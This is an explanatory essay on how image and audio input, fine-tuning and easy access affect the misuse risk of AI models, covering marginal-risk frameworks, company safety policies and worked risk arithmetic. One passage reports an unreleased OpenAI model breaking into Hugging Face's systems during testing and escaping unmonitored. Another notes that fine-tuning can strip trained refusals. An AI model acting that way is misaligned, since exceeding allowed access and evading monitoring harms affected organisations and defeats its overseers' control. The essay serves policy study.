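# How image and audio input, fine-tuning and easy access can make AI models easier to misuse

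## How a less capable model can still be easier to misuse

Misuse of an AI model means using it deliberately to harm someone, as when a fraudster fakes a relative's voice or a thief asks for code to break into a company's network. Developers run their most demanding safety tests on their most capable models, because a more capable model can do more damage. But harm also depends on who can get hold of a model, what kinds of input it accepts and how easily users can alter it, and these factors sometimes make a weaker model easier to misuse.

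Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, is among the most capable models available in late 2026, but Anthropic withholds its full computer-security abilities from the general public. Security teams have to apply for access, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides into three tiers. Everyone else gets models with safeguards that block most security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first let only a handful of organisations use the model, then released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later, with blocks on hacking and sensitive biology.

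Gemma 4 12B is a far weaker model, and anyone can have all of it. Google gives it away, and Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model that runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, takes in photographs and speech, and starts with a couple of clicks in ready-made apps. One of those apps, Google adds in its guide for developers, runs the model offline, so no company is in a position to watch what the user asks. By the time this version came out, people had downloaded models of the Gemma 4 family more than 150 million times. (Downloads are not users, and one developer may account for many of them.)

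### The basic terms

The *capability frontier* is the highest level of a given ability that any existing model has shown. A *sub-frontier model* scores below that level on the abilities being tested. The label is relative because the frontier keeps moving. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Even so, a sub-frontier model may be able to do things that no model could do a year or so earlier.

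*Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial where one group uses the model and another uses something like internet search. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this design in its guidance on testing. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each person on a ladder below a gate, the point at which some harm becomes feasible for them. The rungs include money, training, materials and accomplices, some of which a person may already have. A model supplies some of the missing ones, and the same help can make the harm feasible for a trained expert but leave a novice well short of it.

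*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible, and some writers use it as the test for whether to release a model. Uplift concerns one person and one task, while marginal risk also depends on how many people use the model and what they try to do.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers set by training that determine its output, anyone can download, run and alter. Gemma is open-weight and Claude is not. *Safeguards* are measures meant to stop harmful use, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. A company can apply all of these to a model that runs on its own computers, but when someone downloads a model's weights, usually only the trained refusals come with them. Developers have also put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models. *International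 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records several companies adding protections to their most advanced releases as a precaution against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

### Showing instead of describing

A *modality* is a kind of data a model can take in or produce, such as text, images, audio or video, and a *multimodal model* handles more than one. Image input can make a model easier to misuse because the user can show it a problem instead of describing it. With a text-only model, someone stuck halfway through a practical job has to notice which details matter, know the words for them and write them down accurately. Beginners are bad at this, and leave out details an expert would have asked about because they don't know those details matter. A photograph can include these details even if the user didn't notice them.

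Checking flat-pack furniture assembly is a harmless way to test this skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a benchmark built from 60 photographs of three furniture builds, on which AI scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. Assessing a photo of a half-built bookcase is very different from supervising dangerous work, but both require working out what a person has done so far and what is wrong with it.

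Audio input similarly lets people speak to a model when their hands are busy or they write badly. Video is mostly a combination of images and sound. In one demonstration, Google's developers took one still per second from about five minutes of a filmed presentation and gave Gemma the stills, the soundtrack and a typed question.

Pictures and sound may help to pass on *tacit knowledge*, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. But some models that take in images and audio, such as Gemma, produce only text, as Google DeepMind states on the page that accompanies Gemma's weights. A model of this kind may spot a mistake in a photograph, but it still has to explain the correct hand movement in words. Models that produce pictures or speech raise a separate problem, because their output can itself be harmful, such as a fake recording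 of a real person.

### Adapting the model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Someone collects inputs paired with the outputs they want, and training gradually adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers to similar inputs come closer to the examples. This costs much less than building a model because the general abilities are already there.

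Fine-tuning can make misuse easier in two ways. It can fit a model to a narrow task, so that a middling general model becomes good at one thing. It can also weaken the model's refusals, since those are a product of training too. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists basic fine-tuning among the ways that even people with few resources can reach abilities that refusals had hidden. When fine-tuning only weakens refusals, the model learns nothing new about the harmful subject, which matters for judging how dangerous fine-tuning is.

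### Lowering the cost of entry

*Accessibility* here means how little money, skill, equipment and permission a person needs to use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision to release a model from people's practical ability to use it, which depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. A free chatbot with secret weights can therefore be more accessible to most people than an open-weight model that needs a rack of specialised chips to run.

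Each of the four barriers can be lowered without the others. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Ready-made apps reduce the skill required, as does support for many languages (Gemma 4 supports more than 140). Smaller models need less equipment. Open weights remove the need for permission, because there is no account to suspend or application to reject. Policy writers often call such conditions *affordances*, meaning a model's tools, form of release and number of users, as distinct from its abilities.

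### One service that combined all three

In October 2024 OpenAI began letting paying developers fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of its main models, with images as well as text. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) said that as few as 100 images could improve the model's performance on visual tasks. Developers uploaded examples in a set format, and OpenAI trained the model on its own computers. After an introductory free allowance, training cost $25 per million tokens (the small units into which a model breaks its data).

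Grab, a ride-hailing and food delivery company in Southeast Asia, used 100 examples to adapt GPT-4o to street photographs. The adapted model was 20% more accurate than the original at counting traffic lanes and 13% more accurate at locating speed-limit signs. Another company, Automat, trained GPT-4o on screenshots so that its software could find the right button from a written description. The software's success rate rose from 16.60% to 61.67%.

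OpenAI picked these cases to promote the service, and none of them involves harm, but they show how each route can add to the effect of the others. Image input let the companies show the model a task that would be tedious to describe. Fine-tuning then made the model's general ability to read pictures reliable for a single job. Because OpenAI hosted the process, a customer needed a small set of pictures and a way to pay, where it might once have needed a machine-learning team. In principle, the same combination would help someone with a harmful visual task.

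OpenAI could also have watched what such a person was doing, because it ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. It could also withdraw access to fine-tuning, and is now doing so for commercial or other reasons. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Google has no comparable control over the copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded and can fine-tune at home.

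### A simple model of the trade-off

A short formula shows how a weaker tool could lead to more harm than a stronger one:

expected successes = people able to use the tool × share who attempt harm × chance of success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people can use a strong model and 1% of them attempt some harm. If each of those 10 attempts has a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 1. If 20,000 people can use a weaker model and attempt harm at the same rate, there are 200 attempts. Even if each has only a 4% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 8. Because twenty times as many people can use the weaker model, its success rate would have to fall below 0.5%, a twentieth of the stronger model's, before it led to fewer expected successes.

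*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes a fuller calculation of this type for a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic. It multiplies six factors, including the number of people with the means, their chance of success in the laboratory and the share who would try. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money, and about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In a scenario where future AI coaches people well, the chance of laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% in the first group and from 1% to 11% in the second. Before arrests and other obstacles are counted, the coaching would add about 30,000 capable people with doctorates and 2 million with bachelor's degrees.

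The scenario is hypothetical and the uncertainty is very large. Righetti's central estimate for the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. The calculation shows a weakness in the invented example, which keeps the attempt rate at 1% for everyone. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, and that the graduates' rate doubles once the coaching exists. The short formula also leaves out damage, and eight small frauds may matter less than one break-in at a hospital.

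A more serious difficulty is that the figure of 8 includes people who would have succeeded anyway. To find what the weaker model *adds*, one has to subtract what the same 20,000 people could have done without it:

added successes = people × share who attempt harm × (chance with the model − chance with the best alternative)

The answer swings widely with the alternative, as these equally invented cases show.

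| What the 20,000 people could use before | Successes without the weaker model | Successes it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that works | 0 | 8 |
| Search engines and manuals, with a 3% chance of success | 6 | 2 |
| The stronger model, with a 10% chance of success | 20 | about 0 |

In the last case, people who want to succeed have little reason to switch to the weaker model. A few might still prefer it because it is cheaper or can be run privately, so it could add a little risk.

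Real cases are harder to place in the table. Members of the public can use Fable, for example, so in one sense they already have a stronger model than Gemma. But they may not have it for a task that Fable's safeguards block. For that task, the fair comparison is between Gemma and whatever help they can still get from Fable despite the safeguards, or some other tool. The comparison has to be made task by task, and people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about what a would-be attacker would have used without Gemma, and whether they would have tried.

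There are three views in that disagreement. The first is that a model adds risk only where it lets people do something that existing tools do not. The second is that ease of use adds risk on its own, because many people who could use a harder tool would never bother to. The third is that access to any ability will spread no matter what developers decide, so better defences will protect people more than limits on models.

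## The view that only ability beyond existing tools adds risk

People who hold this view compare a model with what an attacker could already do without it. If a language model gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen that anyone can find on Wikipedia, withholding the model protects nobody, even though its answers may look alarming in a test. It also deprives researchers, hospitals and small companies of a useful tool. They argue that before a model is restricted, someone should establish how much harm its release would add to what would happen anyway.

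In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a method. They compared the misuse that open-weight models make possible with what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. The 25 authors include many academics and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. They conceded that developers lose control of open weights once people have copied them, but argued that this does not show how much *extra* harm will follow.

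According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), several of the same researchers had already proposed in an earlier policy brief that people compare open models with either closed models or pre-existing technologies. The choice affects how much an open-weight model appears to add. It may offer much more than a search engine does, but only freedom from monitoring and account checks when compared with an equally able closed chatbot.

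### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their procedure from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how.

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone hacker works differently from a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Phishing emails, for instance, were common long before language models could write them.
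3. Describe the defences that exist already. A spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition. New defences may themselves use AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become.

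When Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, they judged six incomplete. Four of the studies, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk at all. The authors were careful to add that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one. It just cannot show by itself that open models increase risk. (Nor, of course, does a gap in the evidence show that the added risk is small.)

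In a preliminary analysis of two cases, they rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, attackers had long had automated tools for it, and defenders could use similar tools to find and fix flaws. They rated the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared such a model, non-experts could use it much more easily than Photoshop.

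Kapoor and colleagues counted ease of use by non-experts as part of marginal risk, even where a skilled person could already get a similar result. Their framework is broader than the view that a model is harmless unless it can do something new.

The conclusion about software flaws is dated. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by September 2026 the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra is a closed model, so this does not show what open weights add. But calling the risk from today's open models low would require a new analysis, and the original one included the caveat that the risk would change with models' capabilities.

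### The American draft guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took up the same idea in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines for developers. The draft covers the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces.

Under the draft, a developer first writes *threat profiles*, before training the model. Each profile identifies a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and the tasks in that chain where the model could help. The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It should compare the new model with the tools the attacker already has, including existing AI models. It should also account for physical barriers, such as restricted access to materials, and for how well prepared society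 is to defend itself.

A model usually helps with only part of a serious attack. If it gives excellent advice on a task that attackers already find easy, but the next task needs equipment they cannot get, it adds little risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that attackers may have existing tools that suit them better than a general AI model, and that the real risk may depend much more on controls on physical materials than on the model's abilities.

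Like Kapoor and colleagues, though, the institute did not limit added risk to new abilities. It said developers should consider whether a model would let someone cause harm more cheaply, more often or on a larger scale, and how many malicious people there may be. By that standard, a cheap model with no new abilities could still add risk.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, argued in its comments on the draft that developers need evidence about offenders as well as models. To write a realistic threat profile for abusive images, for example, they should know which kinds are most common and how people typically make and spread them. The group recommended that developers bring in social scientists, who are better placed than technical researchers to find this out.

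### "Uniquely enable" and "net new"

Some AI companies have written similar comparisons into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, compares the policies of twelve companies. In the version of Meta's policy that METR quoted in December 2025, the critical threshold depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Meta says it will stop development if a model crosses that threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Meta defines its lower thresholds, high and moderate, by uplift.

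Read strictly, "uniquely" means that the model is the only way to reach an outcome. A model that let a small group carry out an attack would not meet that test if a state laboratory could already do the same. It might still count as uniquely enabling if the word is read relative to that group. Meta's scenarios favour this second reading because they specify who is acting, including small cells of people with low or moderate skill.

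OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is *net new* if existing tools, without frontier AI, could not produce the outcome, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that experts can already carry out may therefore be net new if AI lets beginners carry it out or makes it much cheaper. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them.

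The severity requirement excludes far more than the net-new test does. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A voice-cloning tool that thousands of petty fraudsters found easy to use would probably never qualify, and OpenAI handles such misuse under its other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only threats that meet all five criteria. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for dangers that don't meet the criteria, but it commits to less for these.

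OpenAI introduced these criteria in April 2025, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents them as one of the revision's main improvements. In May 2026 the company added a separate document on how it meets Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Astra appeared to be reaching the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI formally placed Astra at that threshold two weeks later, so it was still applying the existing framework in September.

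OpenAI's announced changes do not change the net-new test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes closer monitoring, stronger isolation and more alignment work during training. These measures address what a model might do inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and the tools criminals already have hardly matter to that problem. The Hugging Face breach is still relevant to marginal risk, because a developer that misjudges a model's abilities will also misjudge what the model adds to existing tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

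### What the argument assumes

Applied to a particular release, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- *Substitute:* people can already get another tool that does the same job.
- *Quality:* the other tool does the job about as well.
- *Users:* the people who would misuse the new model can use the other tool, and would.
- *Conclusion:* releasing the new model adds little or no misuse.

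Researchers can test the quality premise with benchmarks, by giving two models the same tasks and comparing their scores. But the researcher writes the prompts, gets the software running and can tell a good answer from a bad one. The comparison therefore cannot test the users premise, because it leaves out the people who would misuse the models.

A model can add risk without being more capable than existing tools if it is easier to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trained and 900 untrained people attempt some harm. With an existing tool, trained people succeed half the time and untrained people 1% of the time, which gives 50 + 9 = 59 successes. A new model works no better for trained people, so a benchmark run by experts shows a tie. But because the model is simpler to use, untrained people now succeed 10% of the time. The total rises to 50 + 90 = 140, an increase of 81. The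 same reasoning applies to the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined, where the existing tool is Photoshop.

Controlled trials come closer to testing the users premise because they can recruit people with the relevant level of skill, as one recent trial did with novices in a real laboratory. But a trial mainly shows what people can do with each tool, because the volunteers have agreed to attempt the task and the researchers decide which tools they get. A would-be offender may give up on an awkward tool or never look for it. Researchers need evidence from real cases to learn what offenders would do.

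A defender of marginal risk can accept all of this and reply that the 81 extra successes are marginal risk, correctly measured, and that a developer who looked only at benchmark scores applied the framework badly. That is a good defence of Kapoor and colleagues, and of OpenAI's wording about the threat actor and the cost. But a defender who replies this way gives up the narrower claim that only new *ability* counts, which people rely on when they say that a model must be safe to release because better ones are already available.

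### Materials, facilities and motive

Another argument for this view is that a model may add little harm even if it teaches something nobody could learn elsewhere, because lack of knowledge is often not what stops attackers. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about biological attacks. They cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet, and suggest that information may not be a major barrier anyway. If so, measures aimed at later steps in an attack may be more effective.

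Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research categories, it noted that basic design information is public, while a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. A chatbot cannot supply fissile material. Most people with access to dangerous materials also have no wish to kill anyone, which further reduces the number of likely attackers.

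How reassuring this is depends on how the obstacles combine. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the materials and facilities and, independently, a 20% chance of knowing enough to use them. The chance of success is then 0.02%. A model that doubles the chance of knowing enough, to 40%, raises the chance of success to 0.04%. The increase is tiny for any one attacker, but the overall risk has doubled. Among 10,000 attempts, the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 4, which is a large difference if each success could start an epidemic.

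The argument is stronger if the obstacles are not independent. People with access to a well-equipped laboratory are usually trained to work in one and may not need the model's advice, while people who do need it have no laboratory to use it in. Better information then adds much less risk than the multiplication suggests. It would add more if models also helped people get materials, and OpenAI's tests for biological risk cover acquisition as well as knowledge.

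A lack of motive may still hold people back from harms that happen entirely on a computer, but materials and facilities are barely an obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many prominent image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Someone who wants to make a fake sexual image of a classmate needs photographs of her, which are often online, and a device he probably already owns.

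### Can total risk ratchet upward?

Critics worry that risk will build up as companies repeat the marginal comparison for each new model. Suppose new models are allowed to add up to 5% to the risk from the models before them. Ten releases could each pass and together raise the risk by 63%, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Open weights make this increase harder to reverse, since nobody can withdraw the copies that set the new baseline.

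Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised a version of this objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and said this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, which is consistent with this concern but could have other causes.

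One reply is that a company can compare every model with the same fixed baseline instead of the latest release. Small increases then add up and eventually cross a threshold. Policies differ on which baseline to use, and one company uses both.

| Who makes the comparison | What they compare a model with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Closed models, earlier technologies or another stated reference point | Depends on the choice |
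| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Tools attackers already have, including existing models | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, for weapons uplift | A world without generative AI | No |
| OpenAI, for biological and chemical uplift to novices | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, when relaxing safeguards | Other developers' models and safeguards | Yes |

A fixed baseline stops the ratchet, but it can overstate the risk that a new release adds. If other models already offer dangerous help freely, a company that measures against a 2021 baseline will record a large increase in risk even when its own release changes nothing. People who hold this view would say that blocking such a release has drawbacks and no benefit, and that whoever released the first such model caused the harm.

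OpenAI tries to deal with this by separating two decisions. It uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for helping novices, whatever competitors have done. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

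These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. They do less to stop a general decline in standards, because a company that promises to stay above the weakest competitor can still lower its standards as that competitor does. The main protection is the requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement, and once a careless rival has raised the baseline risk, almost any single release will look like a small addition.

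## The view that ease of use adds risk on its own

People who hold this view argue that a developer can make misuse more likely without improving a model, for example by launching a phone app, cutting the price, adding a language or publishing the weights. None of these changes would raise the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, so a company that chooses its safeguards by test score would have no reason to change them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes it as typical practice for a test result at a certain level to trigger a certain set of safeguards.

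A comparison with existing tools can take ease of use into account, as Kapoor and colleagues' did for fake sexual images. People who hold the present view want developers to go further and assess access in its own right, even for models with unremarkable abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a schematic equation that expresses the idea:

user's effective capability = f(user's own capability, AI's capability, X)

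Here X covers conditions such as the available tools and any restrictions on use. The equation clarifies the claim that a person can become more capable when X changes and the AI stays the same, but nobody could calculate anything with it because f has no specified form.

### Release and access

Solaiman and colleagues objected to the habit of judging a release only by whether it is open or closed. They looked instead at three parts of access:

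- *Resourcing* means being able to host and run a model, or to pay someone else to. It includes the cost of chips, storage, electricity and fine-tuning.
- *Technical usability* means being able to operate the model. It depends on things like chat windows, fine-tuning tools, the skill required, and rules about users' age or country.
- *Utility* means being able to get something useful out of the model. It depends on languages, modalities, and how long inputs and outputs can be.

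Solaiman and colleagues treat utility separately from how well the model performs a task. The two can overlap, since a model that writes good Swahili is arguably both more accessible and more capable.

They applied the framework to four models that were near the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | DeepSeek v3 (open-weight) | GPT-4 (closed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) |
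|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to run it yourself | At least $200,000 | At least $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Price per million tokens of output, if someone else hosts it | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Chat window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image input | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a model was open or closed made less difference than people debating the issue usually suggest. All four models had a chat window and allowed fine-tuning, and a beginner would have found it far easier to use the closed GPT-4 than to run the open Llama at home. The figures are now dated. Gemma 4 12B accepts photographs and speech on a laptop, while neither open model in the table could accept a photograph even on $200,000 worth of chips.

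Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks for each part of access but do not estimate their size. The framework can therefore show that one model is easier to get and use than another, but not how much extra harm will follow.

### Scale and the ability to intervene

As more people gain access to a model, more will benefit from it and more will misuse it. Scale also affects what the developer can do about misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divide the work of handling misuse into deciding what counts as misuse, detecting it, intervening, reducing the system's reach and paying for all of this.

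*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the companies behind general-purpose models have far more leverage over misuse than the businesses that build products on those models, because they decide who gets new abilities and when. But a company that hosts its own model has more monitoring to do as its number of users grows. If it can investigate 1,000 suspicious accounts a week, it can cover all of them when there are 800, but only a fifth when there are 5,000. Stricter automatic filters would help, but they also block innocent requests and drive customers away, and competition pushes companies to make their models easier to use. Adding new languages makes monitoring harder too, since some are mainly spoken in places with few people to monitor abuse.

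With open weights, hosting sites can stop offering a model, which keeps some new users from getting it but does nothing about existing copies.

### What a model can do in a given setting

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), offer a more general way to separate a model from its circumstances. They define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available, and use the idea to distinguish three kinds of capability:

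- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do under any conditions. A chatbot in storage can still hold a conversation in this sense, even though nobody has loaded it.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now. A system that knows how to browse the web cannot do so without an internet connection.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do after gaining further affordances from where it is. A system that is bad at adding six-digit numbers but has a web browser could find an online calculator.

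Philosophers draw a similar distinction. In an example from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), it may be true that Jian can hit a home run, but we can't infer from that whether Jian can hit one on the next pitch.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, a system's affordances depend on how widely people use it, which tools and interfaces it has, whether it interacts with the world during training, and what guardrails surround it. More affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged but increase the other two kinds. They recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, including by releasing it to more people. (The European Union's list of risk sources takes a similarly broad view.)

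Some harms only exist at scale, so the number of users can count as an affordance, even though a chatbot does not become more able to help one person when a million others sign up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that can make phone calls. One call to an emergency line does little harm, but thousands at once could stop real callers getting through.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to adopt this distinction in its misuse guidance, AI 800-1. In response to the first draft, the think tank recommended considering "available affordances" and assessing both a system's absolute capabilities and what it can do with particular tools and supporting software. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, also told the agency that misuse risk depends on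 who has access to a model. But they suggested handling this with a marginal-risk framework, so people can agree that access matters without holding the view in this section.

### What trust and safety workers expect

In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked people who fight online abuse what they had seen and what they expected. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. The 43 participants came from 15 countries and worked in industry, civil society or academia. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

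Participants in every field worried about less skilled offenders. One anti-scam expert imagined people who had never committed fraud seeing how easy it had become and thinking, "Why don't I just do it?" Others mentioned teenagers using "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. An expert on harassment said some abusers had moved to open models as commercial chatbots gained safeguards.

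They also expected attackers to work in languages they do not speak. An anti-scam expert said that a fraudster or propagandist once had to translate material into one language at a time, but can now ask for disinformation in ten languages with one prompt.

Participants said the victims had shifted from celebrities to teachers, students and children. A child-safety expert said that a single photograph or video online is enough to make someone a target, and that a platform would probably act faster for Taylor Swift than for an unknown person.

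The groups did not all expect the same effect. The election experts thought AI might make only a modest difference, because the internet was already full of false claims that nobody removed. The anti-scam experts expected AI to help defenders too, which might preserve the existing balance between defenders and scammers.

These are informed opinions, and some rest on cases that participants had handled. But Kelley and colleagues did not measure how many offenders were new or would have given up without AI, and they acknowledge that the workshop format may have influenced what people said. The participants' remarks combine three arguments, and separating them makes the view easier to judge.

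### More people become able to act

The first argument assumes that many more people want to cause harm than are able to. For example, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limitations. If the assumption is right, tools that are easier to use could let many more people carry out attacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a single attacker may be enough to cause the worst harms.

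Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), modelled biological attacks as a chain of steps. When there are many steps, the likely attacker is powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely attackers. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 10 experts each have a 90% chance of completing each step, and 10,000 amateurs each have a 30% chance. With eight steps, the experts average about 4.3 successes in total and the amateurs about 0.7. If a tool cuts the chain to four steps, the experts average 6.6 and the amateurs 81.

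Past claims about amateur biology give some reason to be cautious about the view that ease of use adds risk on its own. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that amateur biology could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. It quotes a 2003 article that said home molecular laboratories were "not far off". *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who warn that AI companies' focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

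Murray and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of attackers from other causes of cybercrime harm. They modelled the harm from nine kinds of attack as the number of attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. They used logarithms to work out how much each factor contributed to the change in harm. For example, if the number of attackers doubles, attempts per attacker rise by 10%, the chance of success rises by half and damage per success stays the same, harm rises to 3.3 times its original level. The number of attackers accounts for 58% of the increase, because log 2 is 58% of log 3.3.

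No factor was the main driver across all nine kinds of attack. With the best AI of October 2025, harm rose most for phishing by amateurs, which fits the argument. But elsewhere AI did not clearly tend to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. These results are only illustrative, since language models playing experts supplied most of the estimates. Human experts also assessed one scenario, and they predicted much larger increases in harm than the models did.

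The argument would be wrong about a particular tool if the same kinds of people committed the same number of offences after its release as before, or if newcomers tried to commit offences but rarely succeeded. Arrest records could mislead researchers because beginners are probably easier to catch, which would make them look more common than they are.

### Less effort means more impulsive acts

A difficult task gives people time to calm down, get bored or worry about being caught. If a tool reduces an afternoon's work to a minute, more people may act before they have second thoughts. Unlike the previous argument, this one applies to people who could already have done the harm but would not have bothered.

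There is little evidence on whether ease of use adds risk on its own. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of the change in harm. The reasons their simulated experts gave were that more attempts increase the risk of detection and that attackers often lack the infrastructure for them. This finding is at most weak evidence against the view, because the models would count someone who commits a first offence on impulse as an extra attacker, not as an extra attempt by an existing one. The models also cover crimes such as ransomware and espionage, which people rarely commit on impulse.

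The argument is more plausible for a fake nude of a classmate, particularly if the editing tool is built into the site where the photograph is posted, as Grok's is on the social network X. A company could test it by making a random group of users wait ten minutes for an edited picture of a real person. If the wait didn't reduce abusive requests, or if people made the pictures elsewhere instead, the argument would be wrong. A fee or an identity check would be a less clear test, because it would also deter people who plan ahead but don't want to be traced.

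### Removing the last obstacle matters most

When every step in a task is necessary, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of completing each step. If a person has a 90% chance at each of two steps and a 1% chance at the third, the overall chance is 0.81%. A tool that raises the chance at one of the easy steps to 99% increases the overall chance to only 0.89%, while one that raises the chance at the hard step to 10% increases it to 8.1%.

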